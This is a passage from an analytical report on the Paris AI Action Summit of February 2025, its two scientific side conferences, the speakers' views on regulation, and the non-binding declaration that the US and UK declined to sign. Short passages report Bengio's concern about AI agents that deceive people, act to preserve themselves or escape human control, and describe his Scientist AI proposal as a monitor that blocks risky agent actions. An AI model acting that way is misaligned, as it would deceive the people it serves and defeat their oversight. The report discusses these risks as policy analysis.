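LeCun had answered this in an earlier interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, where he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". This ranks the two dangers but doesn't explain how to reduce either. Supporters of open models have a better reply. They argue that a model matters only for what it adds to existing sources. If a weak model gives a would-be attacker nothing that a search engine doesn't, publishing it does little harm. Governments could then leave most releases alone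 and test only the most capable models before release. But this argument becomes less reassuring as open models improve.

Open models also solve only part of the problem that Aghion and Bunel described. A start-up that downloads a model for free may still have to rent computing power from one of the dominant companies. Companies can stop publishing their models at any time. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that Meta has since become more secretive and that Chinese laboratories now lead in open models. The strongest models were still proprietary in December 2026, although LeCun had said in Palaiseau that open models were "slowly but surely" overtaking proprietary ones.

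### LeCun and the word "medieval"

According to Knott's slides, LeCun called AI regulation "medieval" in Palaiseau and said that Europe "has nothing to offer" cutting-edge AI research. Knott is the only known source for either remark. Neither appears in Language Log's transcript, but it covers only a small part of LeCun's 45-minute talk, and he also spoke in the fireside chat that evening.

LeCun has used the word since. At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he said that anyone who blocks AI models because they seem dangerous is being "a medieval obscurantist", according to French Tech Journal. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes a speech at a UN event in which LeCun used the phrase "medieval obscurantism". His comparison was with the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire, which tried to resist the printing press. So he probably said something similar in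 Palaiseau, but he may have meant only restrictions on open models, not all regulation.

The remark about Europe is harder to understand, since Meta had run an AI research laboratory in Paris for ten years. Without the rest of the sentence, the remark is not good evidence of what he thought of European research.

His position elsewhere is more moderate than the single word suggests. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports his argument that rules for research and development would lead to "regulatory capture", where large companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. But he accepted regulating products, according to another article in The Decoder. In a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compared AI to aircraft, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe. TechCentral.ie quotes him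 as saying in 2026, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no."

The worry about regulatory capture is reasonable, because a large company can afford lawyers and safety tests more easily than a start-up. Governments can reduce the problem by limiting the strictest rules to the largest developers, as California did in September 2025.

LeCun's distinction between research and products is less convincing. A model with published weights is often both, since researchers can study it and anyone else can use it. Aviation doesn't support the distinction either, because regulators check an airliner's design before it carries passengers and also require permission for experimental flights.

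The printing press is also an imperfect comparison because an AI agent, unlike a book, can answer follow-up questions and operate a computer. LeCun thought language models were mainly a way to spread knowledge, so the comparison is more natural for him than for people who expect AI to act independently.

### Allen on democracy beyond safety

Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, thought governments should "go beyond mere AI safety" and ask how AI could serve citizens and strengthen democracy. *A Time for Choosing*, an account of her speech from Harvard's Ash Center, describes three visions of technology and power.

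In the first, successful technologists form a natural aristocracy and gradually replace democratic governments with corporate ones. Allen saw DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme, as an attempt to put this into practice. It was then closing agencies and laying off federal workers. In the second, which she associated with effective altruism, technology companies keep control and the state compensates everyone else, for example with a basic income. She objected that people need more than money. Someone living on a basic income might be comfortable but have no influence over the technology that replaced their job, particularly if the rich can spend freely on politics.

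She preferred the third, "plurality" or digital democracy, in which governments and developers design technology to complement people's different abilities and help them take part in political decisions. Bernhard Schölkopf similarly said that the regulation and development of AI should be a matter for the whole of society.

Allen's description of effective altruism is debatable. The movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members want much stricter limits on AI companies. Her request is less specific than Jordan's or Aghion's, because a government that agreed with her would still have to decide which choices to give citizens, and how.

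In 2015, for example, Taiwan's government used Polis, an online tool, to help work out rules for Uber. Participants voted on each other's statements, and the software identified the ones supported by groups that otherwise disagreed. More recently, California has started the first state-run deliberation programme in the United States, and a new law is meant to keep it going, according to the Ash Center. Such exercises give citizens a voice, but participants may not be typical of the public, and the government does not have to follow their advice.

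Public debate cannot show whether an AI system will behave reliably, as safety specialists could also point out, and Allen's view does not require it to. Experts can estimate the chance of an accident, but how much risk to accept, and for whose benefit, is a political question.

### What the hosts wanted from the state

Coulhon told News Tank that the Élysée and the summit's secretariat suggested holding the conference at the Institut Polytechnique. The institute was already planning an event to launch its AI cluster, Hi! PARIS, so the proposal suited it.

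Coulhon's own requests were mainly about resources. He wanted massive investment in computing power, and thought that training smaller models might make this compatible with environmental goals. He also said that a shortage of teachers limited how many AI specialists France could train. Hi! PARIS planned to use its seven years of state funding to triple its number of doctoral students and train ten times as many undergraduates in AI. Correia reports that Laura Chaubard, president of the École Polytechnique, told the conference that society needed "the guiding lights of science and education". All this fits Brynjolfsson's advice, but Coulhon and Chaubard both headed institutions that teach AI, so they had an obvious interest in governments following it.

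When News Tank asked Coulhon how to balance regulation with innovation, he said he would wait to hear from the researchers and the summit.

The published accounts contain almost nothing about what the ministers thought the state should learn from the event. Coulhon mentioned that Clara Chappaz and the minister for research, Philippe Baptiste, had visited three biology laboratories that all relied heavily on AI. The organisers also list Thani Mohamed Soilihi, the minister for the French-speaking world and international cooperation, as present, but quote none of the three. A year later, Baptiste and Chappaz, by then France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI, were on the programme of a follow-up event, for which IP Paris advertised a round table on AI governance.

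## How did the two sets of speakers and audiences differ?

The Palaiseau conference was larger, easier to get into and closer to the French government. The IASEAI conference had better links to international organisations, and its main speakers came from a wider range of professions. Yoshua Bengio was the only leading scientist who spoke at both.

### Speakers and audiences

In this table, the rows on professions and employers cover the ten IASEAI keynote speakers that ICT4Peace listed and the 20 speakers that Institut Polytechnique de Paris featured on its website.

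| | IASEAI conference | Palaiseau conference |
|---|---|---|
| Programme | More than 40 talks | 94 speakers |
| Audience | No published figure | More than 3,800 |
| Main speakers' professions | 5 computer scientists, a physicist, an economist, a journalist, a diplomat and a researcher on AI's social effects | 17 scientists and engineers, 2 economists and a political philosopher |
| Where their main employers are based | US 5, Canada 2, UK 1, Philippines 1, United Nations 1 | US 7, UK 4, France 3, Germany 3, Canada 1, Sweden 1, United Arab Emirates 1 |
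| Technology companies with speakers | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Hugging Face | The same three, plus Meta, IBM, InstaDeep, Owkin and Bioptimus |
| Officials | OECD Secretary-General, UN technology envoy | President's envoy, three French ministers |
| Admission | Free, by invitation after an application | Open registration |

IASEAI does not seem to have published an attendance figure for its 2025 conference. Its second conference, in 2026, drew just over 800 people, and the association had grown by then, so the Palaiseau audience was probably several times larger than IASEAI's in 2025.

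IASEAI's audience was probably more specialised than the Palaiseau conference's, because IASEAI chose its audience from people who had applied, whereas students and entrepreneurs could book a seat at Palaiseau. ENSAE Paris' *Inscrivez-vous pour participer à la conférence "AI, SCIENCE AND SOCIETY"* (2025) reproduces the open invitation to register that Thierry Coulhon, president of the Institut Polytechnique, published a month before the Palaiseau conference.

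None of the IASEAI keynote speakers worked for a European university, although the conference was in Paris. At the Palaiseau conference, 11 of the 20 featured speakers had European employers, counting Google DeepMind and InstaDeep as British. Few people on either list worked outside Europe and North America. Maria Ressa was the only one who worked in a low- or middle-income country, and nobody worked in China or in India, which was co-chairing the summit.

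### Who appeared at both

Bengio is the only person on both speaker lists. A less prominent speaker could also have appeared at both conferences, but they ran at the same time, about 17 kilometres apart.

The two conferences had far more organisations in common than people, so a speaker's employer is a poor guide to which one they spoke at. Google DeepMind's Anca Dragan spoke about AI safety at the OECD, while her colleague Joëlle Barral presented AlphaFold in Palaiseau. Kate Crawford and Ece Kamar of Microsoft spoke at different conferences, as did Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face. Stuart Russell and Michael Jordan, who led the two conferences, are both professors at Berkeley.

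The speakers' jobs are a better guide to how the conferences differed. The three company researchers among the IASEAI keynote speakers all worked on safety, ethics or the social effects of AI. The company researchers who spoke in Palaiseau mostly presented systems that their companies were building. Neither list of speakers includes anyone from OpenAI or Anthropic, although Knott says the heads of both companies attended the summit itself.

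Companies that buy AI were also better represented in Palaiseau. The organisers said businesses took part, and the energy company ENGIE published its own account of the event. Forrester noticed that such companies were missing from the conference at the OECD.

Some people and organisations went to both conferences, including OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit* picks out two highlights, Bengio's presentation of the International AI Safety Report and Danielle Allen's talk on pluralism. Allen gave her talk in Palaiseau, and the Bengio presentation it mentions is probably the one he gave there.

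### Bengio at the OECD

At the OECD, Bengio spoke about the scientific benefits of AI and the difficulty of reducing the risks from autonomous agents, according to ICT4Peace. He said he favoured tightly constrained systems, and two weeks later he and 12 co-authors published a detailed proposal for one, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). They ask whether a "Scientist AI" could be a safer path. It would explain the world and answer questions, but would not act in it or try to please people.

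*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a system with two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the data, and a second component uses those theories to answer questions. Both keep track of how uncertain they are. In the simplest version, the risk of an action is an average over all the theories, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

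Suppose a laboratory asks whether an experiment is safe. One theory is 90% likely and implies no danger, while a rival theory is 10% likely and implies a 50% chance of an accident. The overall risk of an accident is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would put the risk at zero.

This would address both of his subjects at the OECD. Scientists could use the system to speed up their research without giving it any control over events. It could also serve as a guardrail for other companies' agents, by estimating the risk of each action an agent proposes and blocking those above a limit. By April 2025, Bengio was suggesting that this might eventually be a way to build safe agents (*AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, 2025). He worried about agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves.

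The Scientist AI proposal has two obvious difficulties. Anyone could turn a system that answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. A guardrail also has to predict the consequences of an action roughly as well as the agent does, or it will miss dangerous actions. Companies were already spending heavily on agents, while the Scientist AI was still a research plan.

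### Bengio in Palaiseau

Bengio spoke in Palaiseau on the afternoon of 7 February and based his talk on the International AI Safety Report. ELLIS reports that the computer scientist Nuria Oliver joined him to present its findings. The fullest account is by Alfonso Mateos Vicente, the student whose article NetEase republished. He writes that Bengio divided the risks into three groups:

- malicious use, such as deepfakes, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons
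- malfunctions, from biased decisions to catastrophic failures of systems that nobody is properly supervising
- systemic risks, such as lost privacy, disrupted labour markets and greater inequality

Speakers here also discussed science, mainly as a source of danger, because an AI model that speeds up discoveries can also help someone who wants to do harm.

Bengio then discussed inference scaling, which means using more computing power when a model answers rather than when it is trained. The day before, Emmanuel Candès had shown the audience a model that relied on this. Bengio accepted that such methods had improved AI's scientific reasoning and programming, but warned that without matching safety measures they could amplify errors and bias and use more energy. His warning is more convincing about energy than about accuracy, because more reasoning can also correct errors, as it did in Candès's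 model.

He asked governments to base regulation on technical evidence rather than fear or speculation. He also wanted developers to publish detailed "model cards" listing a model's performance, energy use, biases and risks.

Speakers at Palaiseau also discussed agents. The UK government had already highlighted AI's growing ability to plan and carry out complex tasks when it announced the report, and according to ENGIE's account, Bengio explained how to get AGI without autonomous agents. In the closing round table, Philippe Aghion said that true agents did not exist yet and that AI had to remain a tool under human supervision. Bengio considered it wishful thinking to treat these systems as mere tools when companies were trying to make them autonomous. He also feared that a few companies could use the most advanced systems to make their lead permanent.

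He changed his emphasis more than his argument. At the OECD, where most people already accepted that advanced AI was dangerous, he could concentrate on agents and what to build instead of them. In Palaiseau he spoke mainly as chair of an expert review that summarised the evidence without recommending particular policies.

It is harder to tell whether Bengio also softened his tone. Mateos Vicente's account of the Palaiseau talk is calm, but it is mostly paraphrase. Bengio had been much more alarmed when he presented the same report at the École Normale Supérieure in central Paris on 6 February. The Standard's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that he was most scared by the possibility "that humanity could disappear within 10 years". He feared that AI systems might escape human control because of "their own will to survive", and said that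 the Chinese model DeepSeek had sped up the race. He wanted stricter international regulation and much more safety research, which he said received "a tiny fraction" of the money going into AI.

### Access to governments

The Palaiseau speakers had better access to the people organising the summit. IP Paris says it organised the event with the French government. Anne Bouverot, who was preparing the summit for President Emmanuel Macron, opened the event, and three of his ministers attended.

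Yann LeCun and 20 other researchers had dinner with Macron on 5 February, the evening before the conferences began, AFP reported. According to ELLIS, Francis Bach and Bernhard Schölkopf were among them. All three spoke in Palaiseau, but the other 18 guests may have included people from the IASEAI conference.

The most senior officials at IASEAI were Mathias Cormann, the OECD's Secretary-General, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy, who described international efforts to govern AI. They could keep the subject on their organisations' agendas long after the summit. But neither organisation was hosting the summit, and both also sent people to Palaiseau.

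Some of IASEAI's speakers also took part in the summit. Knott lists Geoffrey Hinton, Russell, Joseph Stiglitz and Ressa among the experts at the summit. According to OpenMined, Cormann was on a panel about protecting democracies on 10 February. Bengio shared a stage with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to discuss the EU's code of practice for AI. These were public sessions, though, and the political leaders met separately.

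### Whether one side wanted regulation and the other did not

Knott thought the Palaiseau conference "seemed to feature more people from the anti-regulation camp". This is partly right, because some speakers there wanted governments to hold back from regulating, while nobody is known to have argued against regulation at the OECD. But Knott's only example is LeCun, and the other speakers in Palaiseau were divided.

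Speakers at the fireside chat on the first evening disagreed about regulating AI. According to Mateos Vicente, Jordan wanted governments to wait until innovation had matured, because "regulating too early just makes things more difficult". LeCun feared that harsh rules would stifle open-source AI. Stéphane Mallat replied that everything gets regulated eventually and that without rules a few monopolies might decide society's future. Asuman Özdağlar, an MIT professor, said that regulation was everywhere and was "not inherently a bad thing". She wanted rules that make AI systems easier to understand, because a prediction is of little use to a doctor who cannot see the reasons for it.

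Schölkopf thought technical experts wrote the best regulations, and he disliked the way some people treated regulation as something to be proud of. But he also said that AI "should not be left solely in the hands of engineers and companies", according to Institut Polytechnique de Paris. These views are compatible if society decides what the rules should achieve and experts work out the details.

The next day's round table had even less opposition to government action. Allen said that people should actively choose how AI develops rather than wait for something to go wrong. She compared AGI to the Moon, which belongs to humanity and not to one company or country, and called for more public investment. Aghion wanted competition policy to protect the range of opinions as well as prices. He pointed out that language models' answers to sensitive questions reflect the values of the place the models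 come from, so a market with only a few models could narrow public debate. Bengio also wanted governments to do more, and the fourth panellist, Erik Brynjolfsson, had asked for public investment earlier that afternoon.

The OECD speakers agreed that governments should act but disagreed about what the problem was. Max Tegmark wanted to stop AGI, Dragan worked for a company trying to build it, and Stiglitz was more worried about the companies than about the technology.

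They also disagreed about fairness. Forrester reports that some thought people would have to live with bias, while others were more hopeful. One reason is that different measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in the first group would repay but only 20 in the second. If the bank lends to exactly those who would repay, it approves 50% of one group and 20% of the other. If it approves 35 from each group, it turns away at least 15 people in the first who would repay and lends to at least 15 in the second who would default. Derek Leben of Carnegie Mellon University proposed combining several measures and deciding which take priority. He drew on the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society.

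Gillian Hadfield's view on timing contrasted most clearly with Jordan's. She said nobody yet knew which standards to set. That could be a reason to wait, as Jordan wanted, but she wanted governments to start preparing immediately.

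## What did the summit declaration say, and who refused to sign it?

The declaration of 11 February 2025 set out six broad priorities for AI but committed governments to almost nothing new. China, France and India were among the 58 countries that signed it, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Diplomats had settled nearly all the wording before the two scientific conferences opened on 6 February.

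The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has six paragraphs and a footnote limiting it to civil uses of AI. In EU terms, it is a "non-binding instrument", a political statement without legal force. The first list of signatories included the company Hugging Face and Sciences Po, a university in Paris, neither of which could join a treaty between states.

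### What the six paragraphs contain

In the first paragraph, the signatories call AI a "major paradigm shift" and base their work on three principles: science, solutions and policy standards. The main passage on openness, "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks", comes under "solutions". The wording favours open models but doesn't protect them, because a government that restricted their release could say it was following its own framework.

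The second paragraph calls for AI that is "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and for help so that developing countries can build their own AI capacity. The third lists the priorities:

- wider access to AI
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on jobs and growth
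- sustainability "for people and the planet"
- international cooperation on governance

The rest of the text concerns what governments have done or will do about these priorities, and the verbs matter more than the subjects.

| Paragraph | Subject | Verb | What it requires of a signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A platform for public interest AI | "have launched" | Nothing, unless it is one of the nine founding countries |
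| 3 | AI and energy | "have discussed" | Nothing |
| 3 | Knowledge about AI's effects on jobs | "recognize the need" | Nothing definite |
| 4 | A "global reflection" on safety, human rights and other questions | "underline the need" | Nothing definite |
| 4 | Discussions in other international forums | "take notes" | Nothing |
| 4 | A UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI | "reaffirmed their commitment" | Help to start both |
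| 5 | The Bletchley Park and Seoul summits | "commend" | Nothing |
| 5 | The voluntary commitments made there | "note" | Nothing |
| 5 | Information integrity and transparency | "will keep addressing", "continue the work" | Carry on with existing work |
| 6 | Future meetings | "look forward" | Nothing definite |

Governments have kept the promise about the UN, which is the easiest to check. They have set up the scientific panel, and the dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), an EU official's statement published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), calls the dialogue the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on governing AI. But the Global Digital Compact already included both the panel and the dialogue, so the declaration probably made little difference.

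The other promise is to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", which covers problems such as disinformation. The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the declaration. The signatories set no deadline and named nobody to do the work.

On safety, the signatories agreed that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety" and praised the earlier summits for their part in international cooperation, but they did not announce any further safety work. In Seoul, governments had said they would try to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risks in time for Paris. The final text does not mention thresholds. Transformer's *Leaked*, an article published the week before the summit, quotes the Seoul pledge and points out that the draft did not mention them either.

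The passages on energy and work are mostly about gathering information. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, but set no target for energy or emissions. They also wanted a network of observatories to anticipate how AI will affect workplaces and training. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes the network it joined as voluntary.

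Paragraph 6 lists future meetings, which are a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum on AI ethics that Thailand was to host, the World AI Conference and the UN's AI for Good summit. The list does not include the next summit in the Bletchley Park series, although *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that the French presidency announced on the same day that India would host it.

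### How diplomats drafted it

No public document names the person who wrote the declaration, but French officials probably drafted it. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the British technology minister Feryal Clark said the UK had worked closely with "the French team" throughout. The Biden administration also contributed to the draft, according to Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025).

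A separate working group on AI governance had met for seven months beforehand. Its members were 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society groups, and it tried to map the areas of AI that need governing. Its chairs, an Indian official, Singh, and a French official, Verdier, describe the group in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

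The best record of the drafting is in EU papers, because the European Commission needed the member states' permission to sign. Most of the dates below come from the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the time of the vote comes from its *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | The Commission tells member states that it intends to endorse the summit's statements |
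| 2 December 2024 | Member states authorise it to negotiate |
| 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 | National officials discuss drafts and send comments |
| 30 January | Date on the draft that Transformer obtained |
| 4 February | The Commission submits the "final version" |
| 6 February, 7.09 p.m. | Voting ends, with every member state in favour |
| 11 February | The Élysée publishes the declaration |

The negotiations seem to have weakened the text. *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported on 4 February that negotiators had again lowered their ambitions on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance. They had also given the UN a larger role and the OECD a smaller one.

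The signed declaration is almost identical to the leaked draft of 30 January, but at least one sentence was not yet settled. Paragraph 4 of the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the copy that member states received on 7 February, includes the words "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". The January draft and the signed declaration instead use the phrase "take notes" about discussions in other forums. Either two versions were circulating at once or somebody restored the older sentence after the EU vote. The signed declaration also has a new footnote naming the nine founders of the public interest platform.

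Small changes were therefore still possible after 6 February, but the substance stayed the same. EU governments were voting on an essentially finished text while the first speakers were on stage in Palaiseau and at the OECD.

Italy voted in favour but recorded a reservation. It said it would decide later whether to join the public interest platform, because "there are not enough details about it available to date".

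### Who signed, and why the counts differ

Published totals of signatory countries range from 58 to 64, partly because the Élysée's first list included Estonia twice. The first 58 of its 73 numbered lines were for countries, so it named 57 different ones. The other 15 lines were for organisations, including the UN, the OECD, the European Commission and Inria.

Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the Élysée thought more countries might sign in the hours after the summit. Cambodia presumably did, since it is missing from the first list but appears in the copy of the AI Action Summit declaration on the Canadian prime minister's website. That copy lists Estonia only once and has 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission.

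The correct number of countries is therefore 58, as in The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 61 "countries and regional blocs". Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* gives 62 signatories, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. It is not clear how they reached these totals. The figure of 62 may come from the first list, where the African Union Commission is numbered 62. That list counts Estonia twice and includes the UN and UNESCO.

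All 27 EU members signed individually, so counting the EU separately adds little. Its members make up nearly half of the 58 countries that signed. Participants came from more than 100 countries, so over 40 countries did not sign, but news coverage was mostly about two of them.

### The British refusal

On 11 February, a spokesman for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said Britain had not signed because the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, 2025). Vallance (2025) gave the same explanation two weeks later in *Artificial Intelligence*, another written answer to Parliament, and a third minister, Twycross (2025), repeated it in a letter that July.

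Both complaints fit the text. In the passages on governance, the signatories mostly recognise needs and take note of discussions, and the declaration never mentions national security. The declaration covers only civil uses, but that can't be the whole explanation, because according to the footnote the previous summits took the same approach, and Britain hosted the first of them.

Clark told Parliament that Britain "worked hard to agree text" but could not agree on every part. No minister has published the wording Britain wanted. Clark also said that Britain was not rejecting the summit as a whole, because it had signed other agreements there on sustainability, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on workers.

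Many people suspected that Britain was following the United States. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that Britain should "strongly consider" declining to sign if Washington did. Starmer's spokesman denied any connection, saying "This isn't about the US." The communities minister, Alex Norris, did too, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was 'based on what's best'*. The government's objections may have been sincere, but the decision by the largest AI power not to sign would also have made them easier to act on.

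### The American refusal and Vance's speech

The United States gave no immediate official reason. According to CSIS, it reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This is plausible, since the declaration's title includes the words "inclusive" and "sustainable". European officials were discussing a draft on 14 January, six days before Donald Trump took office. By the final week before the summit, Transformer and Axios had reported that the new administration was unlikely to sign.

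Vice President JD Vance spoke at the Grand Palais on the morning of 11 February. He did not explain the refusal directly, but he made it clear how far the administration's priorities were from those of the earlier summits. Vance (2025), in *Remarks*, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He made four main points:

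- American AI should remain the world's "gold standard", and other countries should choose the United States as their partner.
- Excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
- AI must be free from ideological bias, and governments must not use American AI for censorship.
- AI should make workers more productive and create jobs, and it "will never replace human beings".

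Vance mainly criticised European laws. He said that the EU's Digital Services Act made American companies police "so-called misinformation", and that the cost of complying with its privacy law, the GDPR, had led some small firms to block European users. He also wanted countries to build more power stations and chip factories. He warned, without naming China, that partnership with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long-term".

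Vance's most substantial argument against safety rules was close to LeCun's about regulatory capture. He said that when a dominant company asks for a safety rule, governments should check whom the rule would benefit. This is a good reason to examine each rule, but it only weakly supports having none, because large companies may also benefit from not being regulated. At the summit, OpenAI's Sam Altman dismissed the need for further restrictions in Europe, Newsday (2025) reported.

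The speech is also better evidence of what Vance thought of EU law than of why his government rejected the declaration. The declaration was non-binding and contained no new rules, so it could hardly "strangle" an industry, to use his word. Like the signatories, who wanted to avoid market concentration, Vance did not want "massive players" to dominate AI. Worldcrunch thought the problem was a difference of worldview, and noted that Trump had already pulled the United States out of the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

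Vance left after speaking. Macron replied in his closing address that he too wanted to cut red tape, but that people would reject AI if they could not trust it, and that trust required regulation.

### The summit's other results

Most of the money announced in Paris had no connection with the declaration.

- **Current AI**, a partnership for public interest AI, started with $400 million from backers including the French government, Google, Salesforce and two American foundations. It plans to widen access to data, pay for open-source tools and measure AI's social and environmental effects. It is probably the platform mentioned in the declaration, since the two lists of founding countries are almost the same.
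- **Investment in France** came to about €109 billion in plans that companies had announced for AI infrastructure, according to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025).
- **InvestAI**, a European Commission initiative, aims to mobilise €200 billion. Investors had pledged €150 billion of this and the Commission added €50 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", large computing centres that train AI models.
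- **ROOST**, a project to give away online safety tools, raised $27 million for its first four years. OpenAI, Google and Discord are among its founding partners.
- **The Coalition for Sustainable AI** brings together governments, international organisations and companies that want to reduce AI's environmental impact.

The investment planned for France was roughly 280 times Current AI's initial funding. The comparison is a little unfair, because companies expect to earn their money back from data centres, whereas Current AI is meant to fund things that the market neglects.

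France concentrated on the investment when it reported to other EU governments that May. Its summary, in the Council of the European Union's *AI and follow-up of the AI Action Summit* (2025), calls the summit "a diplomatic success, but also an economic one". The summary describes InvestAI in some detail and does not mention the declaration.

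## How far did the declaration reflect what either conference had asked for?

The declaration covered most of the subjects that speakers raised at the two conferences, but its signatories rarely promised the measures those speakers wanted. On balance it was closer to the views expressed in Palaiseau, mainly because it favoured open models and contained nothing about losing control of AI. Neither conference seems to have caused these similarities, since every passage that resembles a speaker's request was already in the draft of 30 January, a week before the first talks.

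### The comparison by theme

In this table, "call" marks a request from IASEAI's call to action. The other requests came from individual speakers or from the Palaiseau organisers' summary. A match is full if the signatories accepted the request as worded, and partial if they shared the aim but promised less.

| Theme | IASEAI conference | Palaiseau conference | Declaration | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
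| Binding safety standards | Adopt them (call) | Regulate equilibria, not algorithms (Jordan) | Signatories "note" voluntary commitments | Absent for both |
| International cooperation | Cooperate globally (call) | No known request | Signatories reaffirm plans for a UN dialogue and scientific panel | Full for IASEAI |
| Public research money | Fund more research (call) | Invest massively in computing power (Coulhon) | A platform to support "compute, talent, financing", but no research budget | Absent for IASEAI, partial for Palaiseau |
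| Loss of control and AGI | Do not build AGI (Tegmark); prove safety before release (Russell) | No known request | Nothing | Absent for IASEAI |
| Openness | No known request | Make models open-source and transparent (a majority, according to the organisers) | "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks" | Partial for Palaiseau |
| Concentration of power | Use regulation and taxes against dominant companies (Stiglitz) | Strengthen competition policy (Aghion) | "avoiding market concentration", with no measure | Partial for both |
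| Energy use | Make companies disclose energy sources and emissions (Crawford) | Use smaller, more efficient models (several speakers) | An observatory with the International Energy Agency | Partial for both |
| Work and productivity | Prevent social disruption (call); counter inequality (Stiglitz) | Invest in education (Brynjolfsson) | A network of observatories on jobs; AI to foster "productivity, skill development" | Partial for both |
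| Information integrity | Make platforms responsible for what they spread (Stiglitz) | No known request | Signatories "will keep addressing the risks" | Partial for IASEAI |

The declaration fully matched only one of IASEAI's requests, and that match means little because governments had agreed to the UN dialogue and panel five months earlier. The signatories also met a request, too general for the table, that governments recognise the significance of new developments in AI. They called AI "a major paradigm shift" in the first paragraph.

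The widest gap is on safety. The European Commission had told EU governments in November 2024 that the summit's statements would be non-binding. The signatories could still have promised to pass binding laws at home, or to finish the work on risk thresholds that governments had begun in Seoul, but they did neither. One AI governance expert, who spoke anonymously to Transformer, had hoped only that governments would say they intended to prepare for the possibility of companies being able to build AGI within a few years.

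The declaration's omission of AGI is consistent with the Palaiseau organisers' reported consensus that AGI might never exist. It reflects the conference as a whole less well, because Yoshua Bengio warned in his plenary there of catastrophic failures in poorly supervised systems.

The declaration came closest to what the Palaiseau conference had asked for on openness. The signatories favoured open models and opposed market concentration in separate paragraphs, but unlike the scientists, they didn't present open models as a remedy for concentration. The declaration has only three words on market concentration and no measure that would noticeably affect a large company. eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade and development, thought the summit had been "very critical of AI monopolies" and that the technology giants should not be particularly pleased, which is too generous as a description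 of the declaration.

The signatories chose to gather information on energy, as Kate Crawford wanted, but she also wanted regulators to compel companies to provide it. An observatory without that power has to rely on what companies publish and estimate the rest. Some of the declaration's critics still welcomed the observatory. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, who had spoken at the IASEAI conference, called it an "important step forward".

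The sentence on information integrity was new for these summits. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders welcomed it, noting that the 2024 Seoul declaration had not mentioned the subject, but criticised the lack of concrete measures. It published seven recommendations of its own, including that AI developers should answer for harm to people's right to reliable information, and should get consent from media outlets and pay them before using their work. Joseph Stiglitz had made similar arguments about accountability and payment at the OECD. Reporters Without Borders also recommended that governments introduce criminal penalties for people who intentionally publish manipulative deepfakes, and regretted that the EU, which had endorsed the declaration, was dropping its directive on liability for AI.

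### Whether either conference influenced the text

Similarities between the declaration and the conferences' requests are weak evidence of influence, because almost any large meeting on AI in early 2025 would have produced requests about energy, jobs and openness. Better evidence would be a draft that moved closer to a speaker's request after 7 February, an official who credited one of the conferences, or a person who worked on both a conference and the declaration.

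The drafts suggest that the conferences had little influence on the AI Action Summit declaration, because the text barely changed after EU governments received a copy on 7 February. One of the few small changes was a footnote linking the planned dialogues on governance to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process that began two decades earlier. No speaker at either conference is on record as asking for any of these changes.

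No minister or diplomat seems to have publicly credited either conference with influencing the declaration, and France's May 2025 report to other EU governments mentions neither. The closest thing to such credit is a prediction by the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, which hosted one of the conferences. It wrote on 10 February that its conference had laid the groundwork for reflection that "will influence public policy".

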